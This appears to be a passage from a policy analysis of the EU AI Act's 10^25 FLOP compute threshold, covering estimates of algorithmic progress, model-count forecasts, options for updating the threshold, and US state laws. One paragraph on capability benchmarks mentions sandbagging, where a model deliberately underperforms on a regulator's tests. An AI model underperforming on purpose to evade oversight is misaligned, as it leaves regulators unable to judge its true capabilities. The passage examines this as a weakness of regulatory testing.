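The Commission began collecting advice soon after the Act entered into force. From September 2024 to June 2025, the JRC ran a pool of outside experts to advise on how to classify models (JRC, 2025). The pool produced six reports, including Erben and colleagues' study of compute thresholds.

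By July 2025 a change seemed close. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at the AI Board meeting of 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut it. The Act already contained a rebuttal procedure, so they presumably wanted one that was easier to use or better defined.

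The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plan to simplify EU digital laws. This made sense procedurally, because the Commission could change the threshold on its own but needed Parliament and the Council for the rest. But the separation also meant that no legislative timetable put pressure on the Commission to change the threshold.

No delegated act seems to have followed the September meeting. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. Bertuzzi called the issue an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while staying predictable for companies.

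The European Parliament and the Council then had a chance to change the compute threshold themselves when they amended the AI Act, but they left Article 51 as it was. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that entered into force on 27 July, mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. It did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out. The legislators amended Article 97 only to add new delegated powers to the list. They kept the Commission's power over the threshold and set no deadline for using it.

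Enforcement began a week later with the compute threshold agreed in 2023. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep pace by pointing to the scientific panel's recommendations and to guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models. The article does not mention a new threshold being announced. The panel's advice might eventually provide the technical case for one, but it does not appear to have led to a change so far.

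The AI Board met again on 18 November, with an agenda that included a review of technological developments and a discussion with the leaders of the scientific panel (Uuk, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* mentions no decision on the threshold in its summary of the meeting. It also describes an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about their compute. Without that ability, a new threshold would still depend on companies' own figures.

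Procedure is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay, since the Commission can adopt a delegated act without winning a vote in Parliament or the Council. Deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold is harder. Raising it would suit France and Germany and fit the Commission's reading of "high-impact" capabilities, but it would also remove the presumption from some models while, as Uuk reports, the Commission is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Lowering it would cover more efficient models but add to the burden on the companies that the two governments wanted to help.

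## How fast does a fixed compute threshold lose its meaning?

As training methods improve, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. If g is 3, a capability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach this year will take 3 × 10^24 next year. Published estimates of g range from about 2 to 60. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year.

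### The threshold three years later

Suppose the EU wanted its threshold to keep covering every model at least as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP when the legislators chose the number. After one year, developers would need only 10^25 ÷ g FLOP for such a model, and after two years 10^25 ÷ g^2. After t years the threshold would have to be:

T(t) = 10^25 ÷ g^t

Negotiators agreed on the number in December 2023, so three years takes the calculation to the end of 2026. For g = 3 and g = 6, the results are:

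10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

10^25 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22

The lower result is less than half of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicator for whether a model counts as general-purpose. The threshold would have to fall tenfold about every 25 months at g = 3, and about every 15 months at g = 6.

A threshold meant to follow the largest training runs would move the other way. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The AI Act's threshold therefore started at about a fifth of the largest run. With fivefold growth, keeping it at a fifth for three years would require:

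10^25 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^27

That is about 3,400 times the capability-based threshold for g = 3, and 27,000 times the one for g = 6. The fivefold growth rate is a long-run trend and may have slowed recently, which would make the gap smaller.

The two calculations disagree because models trained with 10^25 FLOP can get much better over time and still fall further behind the best models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability scale. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gain about 0.55 points a year, while better methods add about 0.3 with compute held constant.

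If a developer trained a new model with exactly 10^25 FLOP every year, its model would be about 0.9 points better after three years, which is most of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The leaders would have gained about 1.65 points, leaving the developer 0.75 points further behind them. The developer's progress is a reason to lower the threshold, while its growing gap with the leaders is a reason to raise it.

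### How researchers estimate g

The best-known estimate of g is about 3. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well the models predicted two standard collections of text. A statistical model then separated the effect of scale from that of better methods. The compute needed for a fixed score halved about every 8 months, which gives:

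g = 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The data end before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so the estimate is best treated as historical.

The *Rosetta Stone* study covers newer models and a much wider range of abilities. Ho and colleagues assume that capability depends on training compute as follows:

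capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, and the yearly saving is g = e^(Δb/k). To estimate k, they needed groups of models that differed in size but shared the same methods and data. They found three, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models:

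g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of g is very sensitive to k, because the less compute contributes to capability, the more of the observed progress better methods must explain. The Llama 2 models alone give a g of about 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give about 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1 to 50. If g is 1, 10^25 FLOP means the same as it did in 2023, but if g is 50, it lost its original meaning within months.

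MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of capability levels, it finds the least compute with which any model had reached that level by each date, and measures how fast that minimum fell. The median rate is 16× per year, and a weighted average is about 60×. Overall, MIRI expects a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

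As a check, MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests. A tenfold saving in that time corresponds to a g of about 40. The comparison shows that such rates occur, but it covers only one pair of models from one developer.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's review of these and other estimates, gives its author's best guess as 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI models, and most of the estimates depend on its figures for training compute.

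| Estimate | What it covers | g | Range | 10^25 FLOP after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1 to 50 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI | Informal guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 10^22 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 | 2.4 × 10^21 to 4.6 × 10^19 |

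The last column applies the formula to each central estimate. Small differences in g become large ones because the formula cubes them.

### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measures catch-up progress, or how little compute developers need to reach a capability level that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first. Later developers know that the level can be reached, may have read about the methods, and can use the earlier model to produce training data. They can also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models where they could identify them, because the compute figures for those models omit the compute used for the larger model. MIRI considers this exclusion unprincipled, since developers will normally use existing models to build new ones.

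MIRI has the better argument for a legal threshold, because a regulator estimating how much compute it takes to build a model of a given capability should include the shortcuts developers use. The lower estimates are more relevant to how fast the most advanced models will improve, since their developers have no better model to catch up with.

However, MIRI's rates are noisy, ranging from 2 to about 30,000 a year across individual capability levels. The highest is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less. Grok 3 had used far more compute than the level required, so the rate overstates how much training methods improved in that week.

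In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the results. When MIRI's researcher repeated the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell from about 60× to 44× per year, but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The median is therefore the safer figure to use, though the critic still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests.

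The figure of 60 also becomes implausible over three years. At that rate, 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP would be enough to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023. By the usual formula, that would train a billion-parameter model on about eight billion tokens, around a two-thousandth of the text used for Llama 3.1 405B. Such a model would be very unlikely to compete with the leading models of 2023. Rates that developers achieve over a few months probably can't be compounded for years.

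The lower estimates also have problems. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The study also does not cover the later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

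A comparison in the same review avoids some of these difficulties. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to derive a g of 2 to 5 from this improvement. Overall, a value between 3 and 10 seems reasonable for the AI Act's purposes. Even at 3, developers at the end of 2026 could match the original 10^25 FLOP model with about a twenty-seventh of the compute.

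### Gains that depend on scale

The drift formula assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models and removed improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 expected from multiplying the individual savings.

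These savings were far too small to explain the 2024 study's estimate that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues therefore compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level, which took larger training runs.

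In an extrapolation to the training runs of 2023, two changes accounted for 88% of the gains that could be reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch to transformers and a later correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more training text. On this view, much of the apparent yearly progress came from using a few ideas at larger and larger scales. Progress at small scales was much slower.

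Epoch AI calculates that these results imply a g of about 2.2 at 10^23 FLOP. It notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. The AI Act's threshold is another two orders of magnitude higher. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent gains.

Other work supports the idea that the benefit of some algorithmic improvements depends on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, and finds that some improvements bring little benefit, or even make results worse, at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this dependence as established and describes an extreme case in which better methods raise capability only if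 a developer has enough compute to use them. The available experiments are too small to show how strong the effect is near 10^25 FLOP.

If savings do shrink at smaller scales, the capability-based threshold falls more slowly than the formula predicts. Suppose g is 6 for training runs near 10^25 FLOP, but 4 at the next step down and 3 at the one after that. The threshold after three years would then be:

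10^25 ÷ (6 × 4 × 3) ≈ 1.4 × 10^23

This is three times the result for a constant g of 6. The numbers are invented, but they show why the formula is least reliable far below the starting point. Distillation has the opposite effect, because it gives small models some of the benefit of large training runs.

The uneven gains from algorithmic progress also provide some support for using a compute threshold at all. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that this progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. If this continues, the most capable models will usually come from large training runs, even as the compute needed for any fixed capability falls.

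### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP?

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26, according to Epoch AI data cited by Kumar and Manning. Their median forecast is that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 will have passed 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148).

Their forecast starts with the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and count how many exceed each threshold. Because total compute keeps growing, more models cross a fixed threshold each year than the year before.

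The number of models close to the largest training run is much more stable. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 models a year to use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. These yearly figures are not directly comparable with the 165, which is a running total. Still, they show that the number of models above 10^25 grows mostly because more models pass a fixed threshold, and much less because the leading group grows.

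The forecast is only a rough guide to the AI Office's workload. Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, for instance those that cost over a million dollars to train or have over a million monthly users, so it leaves out some less prominent ones. But it also counts some models that will never be on the EU market, such as Chinese models available only in China, for which providers have no duties under the AI Act.

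Erben and colleagues made a much less precise projection for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their confidence intervals run from 25 models at the lowest point to 2,007 at the highest, a range too wide to be much use for planning staff numbers. The lower figure was already out of date, since Epoch AI had counted about 30 models in April 2025. The upper figure is far more models than the AI Office could have examined closely.

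### What a FLOP count misses

Even a perfectly updated threshold would not capture gains from late training that uses little compute, such as the step AllenAI used for Tülu 405B. These gains matter more now that developers do more training after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many problems and the training program rewards the methods that work.

Erben and colleagues estimate that one common kind of later training, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, later training took about 20% of the total. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models showed a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. On those tests, a reasoning model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, might therefore match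 an older kind of model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

Gains from later training can also be narrow. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that took about 2% as much compute as its original training. Small models like this one still seem to be less flexible across subjects than larger models. A high score on one test therefore doesn't mean that a small model has the broad capabilities the AI Act addresses.

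Distillation creates a different problem, because the count can leave out most of the compute behind a model's capabilities. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT while using only 3% of its training compute. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used in running the larger model to train the smaller one, but not the compute used to train the larger model itself. Distillation helps developers follow the leaders more than overtake them, because someone must first train the larger model. But it can still put last year's most advanced capabilities into models below the threshold.

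Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work on each question for longer, which uses compute after release and so adds nothing to the training total. The same model can be much more capable for a user who pays for longer reasoning than for one who wants an instant reply. MIRI argues that the extra cost makes little difference to the danger, citing a study in which language models developed working cyberattack code for about $24 per success. That is persuasive for tasks that are already cheap, but for tasks at the limit of what models can do, the cost of running the model may still determine who can use the capability.

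A newer model can be more capable than an older one despite using less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 in its high-effort setting scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress by the leading models. Part of the difference comes from GPT-5's reasoning at the time of use, since GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which performed similarly. Both comparisons depend on outside estimates of compute.

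Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them through later training that uses little compute, but they saw no sign of this in 2025. Their view now looks less secure, because Epoch AI's later review describes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. One year does not establish a trend, however, and developers may return to larger training runs.

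GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are probably both above 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Act's presumption would apply to both. It would not apply to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this model took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than 40% of the threshold, but it reached the highest capability level in MIRI's analysis. The heavier duties would apply to such a model only if the Commission designated it individually.

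## What rule could keep a compute threshold current?

The right rule depends on which models the EU wants the threshold to cover. A threshold for every model that can match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 has to fall over time, while one for only the leading models has to rise. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues advise the EU to use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for close scrutiny, because better algorithms make it increasingly difficult to track a fixed level of capability with a FLOP count.

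They give two other reasons why a threshold might need to rise. A model that was once risky may become less so as society adapts, for instance when people use other models to defend against it. The regulator also has limited staff, so it can assess only so many models thoroughly.

### Three ways to update the number

The most automatic option sets the threshold at a fraction of the compute used in the largest known training run, such as a tenth. The threshold then rises as developers scale up, without a new decision each time. But a company planning a model cannot be sure whether the threshold will cover it, because that depends on what its rivals train in the meantime. Leading developers could also influence the threshold through what they disclose. Erben and colleagues think the most serious weakness is that the rule follows growth in compute and may miss models that reach the same capabilities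 with less compute.

They also suggest tying the threshold to the overall growth trend of the leading models, so that one unusually large training run would have less effect on everyone else.

Alternatively, the regulator could review the threshold on fixed dates, perhaps once or twice a year, after consulting industry and technical experts. This leaves time to examine the evidence on risks and on the regulator's own capacity. However, companies that know the dates can time their projects around them and choose what to disclose before each review. The threshold can also become outdated between reviews. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so the largest runs roughly double in six months, and a regulator that reviews the threshold twice a year would have to allow for the next doubling when setting it.

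The remaining option is continuous assessment by an expert body, such as a scientific panel or a dedicated office, which could respond to a breakthrough as soon as it saw the evidence. This would require permanent expert staff and clear rules to keep the body accountable. A change in the threshold could unexpectedly bring a company's models under assessment. Companies could also disclose capabilities they had no plan to release, to prompt a change that hurt a competitor.

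Strategic disclosure is a problem for all three options, so it is a poor reason to choose one over another. Better verification of companies' figures would help with any of them.

Erben and colleagues are not entirely consistent about which option they prefer. In their summary they suggest reviews twice a year, run by the enforcement authority with advice from technical experts. In the chapter on implementation they lean towards continuous assessment, mainly because permanent staff would build expertise that an occasional committee lacks. They partly reconcile the two in the summary by including continuous monitoring in the review system and letting the experts call an extra review. But the difference matters to companies, which would know in advance when the threshold might change under scheduled reviews but not under continuous assessment.

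The proposed safeguards would narrow this difference. The regulator could set a minimum period between changes and keep a separate procedure for emergencies. It could also publish a non-binding projected range for future thresholds, which would help companies plan training runs that last two to six months.

The EU's current procedure would make frequent changes difficult. If the threshold changed twice a year, Parliament and the Council could still be entitled to object to one change when the next was due.

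### The case for 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP now, because 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Kumar and Manning's yearly forecasts show how closely a 10^26 threshold would meet the goal of covering 10 to 20 models. The table gives their median forecast of the total number of models released above each level by the end of each year.

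| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |

On these figures, a threshold of 10^26 is about right for 2026 but too low by 2027. The totals include models that newer ones have overtaken, so they overstate how many would need close attention at any one time. Even so, a threshold raised from 10^25 to 10^26 would be as far behind the largest runs as before in less than two years. Those runs grow tenfold in about 17 months if they grow fivefold a year, and in about 20 months if they grow fourfold.

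Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because one low enough to cover newer, more efficient models would also cover many old ones. The EU might then need an extra condition to exclude the old models, such as a cut-off based on development date. They would prefer the Commission to designate the few smaller models that cause concern. Relying on designation is reasonable only if the Commission notices those models in time.

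The advice also depends on training compute growing faster than algorithmic efficiency. Erben and colleagues thought this was still true in 2025, though they acknowledged how uncertain the measurements were. It may not be true if efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, the range that seems reasonable for the AI Act. Erben and colleagues suggest that the authorities fund their own experiments on individual improvements, like those of Gundlach and colleagues. Experiments at the scale of the largest models would be prohibitively expensive, so even a well-funded regulator would have to extrapolate from smaller experiments.

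### Following the largest run

Kumar and Manning describe a "frontier-connected" threshold, which is based on the largest training run. At the start of each quarter, a regulator would record the compute used to train the largest existing model. The stricter duties would then apply to any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that compute. Fixing the number for three months would give developers some certainty, though a training run can easily last longer than that.

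The regulator could adjust its workload by setting the threshold at a different fraction of the largest run. At about a third, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 6 to 8 new models a year, roughly half as many as at a tenth. At about a thirtieth, it is 20 to 24. A regulator with enough staff for only eight thorough assessments a year could start at a third.

These numbers are stable partly because the forecast assumes that the largest run keeps growing. If the leaders stop scaling up, others catch up and the workload rises. The largest 2024 model in its data, OpenAI's GPT-4o, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than Google's Gemini Ultra had used the year before. For 2024, the forecast gives a median of 31 models within a factor of ten of the largest, about twice the 14 to 16 a year it gives for 2025 to 2028. The historical counts also varied, from 7 models in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023.

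Using a frontier-connected threshold also means assuming that risk depends on how a model compares with its rivals. Kumar and Manning point out that a fixed threshold may be better if the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute. A threshold tied to the largest training run would suit a regulator that wants early warning of new capabilities, but not one that wants to keep monitoring every model that can help someone build a weapon.

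### Five models under three rules

Five well-known models show where the rules differ. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate from the usual formula is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek has published the figures needed to apply the same formula to DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

OpenAI and xAI have not published training compute for the other three models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26, and Grok 3 somewhat less than Grok 4.

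The table applies each rule as of each model's release date, with the threshold at that time in brackets. Under the one-tenth rule, the threshold is a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model already released. Under the constant-capability rule, the threshold starts at 10^25 in December 2023 and falls by a factor of three each year. GPT-4 came out before then, so the table uses the starting value for it.

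| Model and release | Training FLOP | Fixed 10^25 | One tenth of the largest run | Constant capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes (below 10^24) | Yes (10^25) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes (5 × 10^24) | Yes (5.3 × 10^24) |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No (5 × 10^24) | Too close to call (3.3 × 10^24) |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 4 to 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes (5 × 10^24) | Yes (2.8 × 10^24) |
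| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes (4 to 5 × 10^25) | Yes (1.8 × 10^24) |

The rules agree on four of the five models. Only large errors in the compute estimates would change this, except perhaps for GPT-4, whose estimated compute is only about twice the fixed threshold. According to Erben and colleagues, the two standard ways of estimating compute usually give results within a factor of two of each other.

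DeepSeek-V3 is the difficult case. Erben and colleagues cite it as a recent example of algorithms reducing the compute needed for a given capability. The fixed rule and the rule based on the largest run would not cover it. Whether the constant-capability rule would cover it depends on the assumed rate of efficiency growth. At a factor of six a year instead of three, the threshold in December 2024 would have been 1.7 × 10^24, well below DeepSeek-V3's total. Published estimates of this rate range from about 2 to 60, so it would be very hard to defend in court a rule that made a company's legal duties depend on it.

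The rules differ more when they apply to models already on the market. After Grok 4's release, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the heavier duties would no longer have applied to GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 405B. Under the constant-capability rule, they would still have applied to both and, by then, clearly to DeepSeek-V3 as well. Any rule for updating the threshold therefore has to specify whether it applies only to new models or also to existing ones.

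A threshold tied to the largest run can also move abruptly. Grok 3's release would have raised it from 5 × 10^24 to at least 4 × 10^25, an eightfold increase caused by one company. Another developer halfway through a 2 × 10^25 run would have gone from well above the threshold to well below it. The fixed 10^26 threshold that Erben and colleagues recommend would avoid such jumps, but would cover only two of the five models, Grok 3 and Grok 4.

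### Tests, costs and company size

Some critics would rather replace compute as the measure than update the threshold. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate capable small models individually, and that setting the threshold to capture the top models gives it a clear purpose. The second reply is a reason for the threshold to move with the leading models, but not for it to cover 10 to 20 models instead of 5 or 50. The right number depends largely on how many models the regulator can assess.

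A capability test would measure more directly what the AI Act is concerned with. A companion study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes testing models on varied benchmarks and combining the scores through principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into one or a few numbers. The Commission could use these numbers to identify the most capable models. A model like DeepSeek-V3 could then qualify on its results, however little compute it had used.

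Erben and colleagues see several problems with relying on benchmarks. Nobody can test a model before it exists. Scores can change with the wording of a question, and a model that fails a test may still show the ability when prompted differently. A developer could also deliberately make a model underperform ("sandbagging") or submit a different version from the one it sells. Sandbagging would hurt sales, since developers use high scores to attract customers, but they could try to score low only on the regulator's tests.

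A varied set of benchmarks and a standard way of asking the questions would reduce some of these problems. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use benchmarks together with compute. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), argue that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but the best available initial filter for finding models that need further scrutiny. This is the most convincing defence of compute thresholds, because a filter can cover some harmless models as long as later tests can exempt them. Regulators would still need another safeguard for the dangerous models the filter misses.

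Training cost is another candidate. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. Computation becomes cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so after three years the same budget would buy about 2.5 times as much:

10^25 × 1.35^3 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25

A cost threshold would therefore rise slowly in FLOP terms without amendment, though not nearly as fast as the largest training runs have grown. Erben and colleagues see little advantage in using one, because cost estimates are very uncertain and it is unclear whether they should include salaries and failed experiments.

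A law can also base its threshold on the size of the company. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally measured size by spending, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total and had trained at least one "frontier model", defined as a model that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. The definition also included models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, so it would have covered models that a simple FLOP count misses.

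New York later replaced this definition with one close to California's, which uses revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Revenue is easier to check than training cost and does not depend on algorithms. But it does not measure anything about a particular model, and a well-funded new company can train a very capable one before it has many customers. The American laws use revenue in addition to compute, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

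### Who can change the number in American states?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers of these models face the heaviest duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts integer and floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with too little revenue to count as large must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

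By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. These considerations would count against a pure capability test, because a company can run one only once it has a model.

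The Department can only recommend a new number, and the Legislature has to pass a law to adopt it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, but the Legislature removed that power. The Governor of California (2025) nevertheless listed the yearly recommendations under "Responsiveness" when announcing the law. They do at least create a public occasion to ask whether 10^26 is still right. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can change its number but has no deadline for deciding whether to do so.

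New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the office must publish a yearly report from January 2028 that includes any updates the office recommends to the law. The report goes to the governor and leading members of the legislature.

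The New York office can also make rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting requirements, so it has more power than California's Department of Technology. But the law does not expressly let it change the 10^26 threshold, and an agency normally can't use implementing rules to override a statutory definition. In practice, the legislature would have to amend the number. The office could respond to new technology by asking developers above the threshold for more information, but that would not extend the law to models below it.

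Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will administer it in consultation with the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* itself contains the definitions, so the General Assembly can change the threshold by amending it.

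The three states now use the same threshold, but each legislature can change its own. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations and the others stayed at 10^26, a large developer's new model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would count as a frontier model in New York and Illinois but not in California. California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition where this fits the purposes of the state law, but it has no similar duty to follow New York or Illinois.

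## Does an unchanged threshold do as much harm in chemicals law as in AI law?

An unchanged threshold does harm when its meaning changes. On the available figures, the meaning of 10^25 FLOP changes more in half a year than that of one tonne has since 2006. However, tonnage was a rough guide to exposure from the start, and a badly chosen threshold can do harm even if its meaning stays the same.

### How long a tenfold change takes

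If a quantity grows or shrinks by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to change tenfold is:

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

For the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, this gives about 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year and 1.3 years if it improves sixfold. For a quantity that grows by 2% a year, the result is very different:

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.02 ≈ 116 years

The 2% figure is only an illustration, because there is no agreed measure of how the risk per tonne of chemicals changes from year to year. At that annual rate, the change over the 20 years since 2006 would be about 49%. If efficiency triples each year, AI developers reach the same change in a little over four months.

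Actual EU chemical volumes happen to have changed at similar rates. Cyprus Mail's *Hazardous chemical use drops by 47 million tonnes across EU* (2025) reports figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, showing that in 2024 the EU produced 224 million tonnes of chemicals, 15% less than in 2014, and consumed 232 million tonnes, 18% less. These are average falls of about 1.6% and 2.0% a year.

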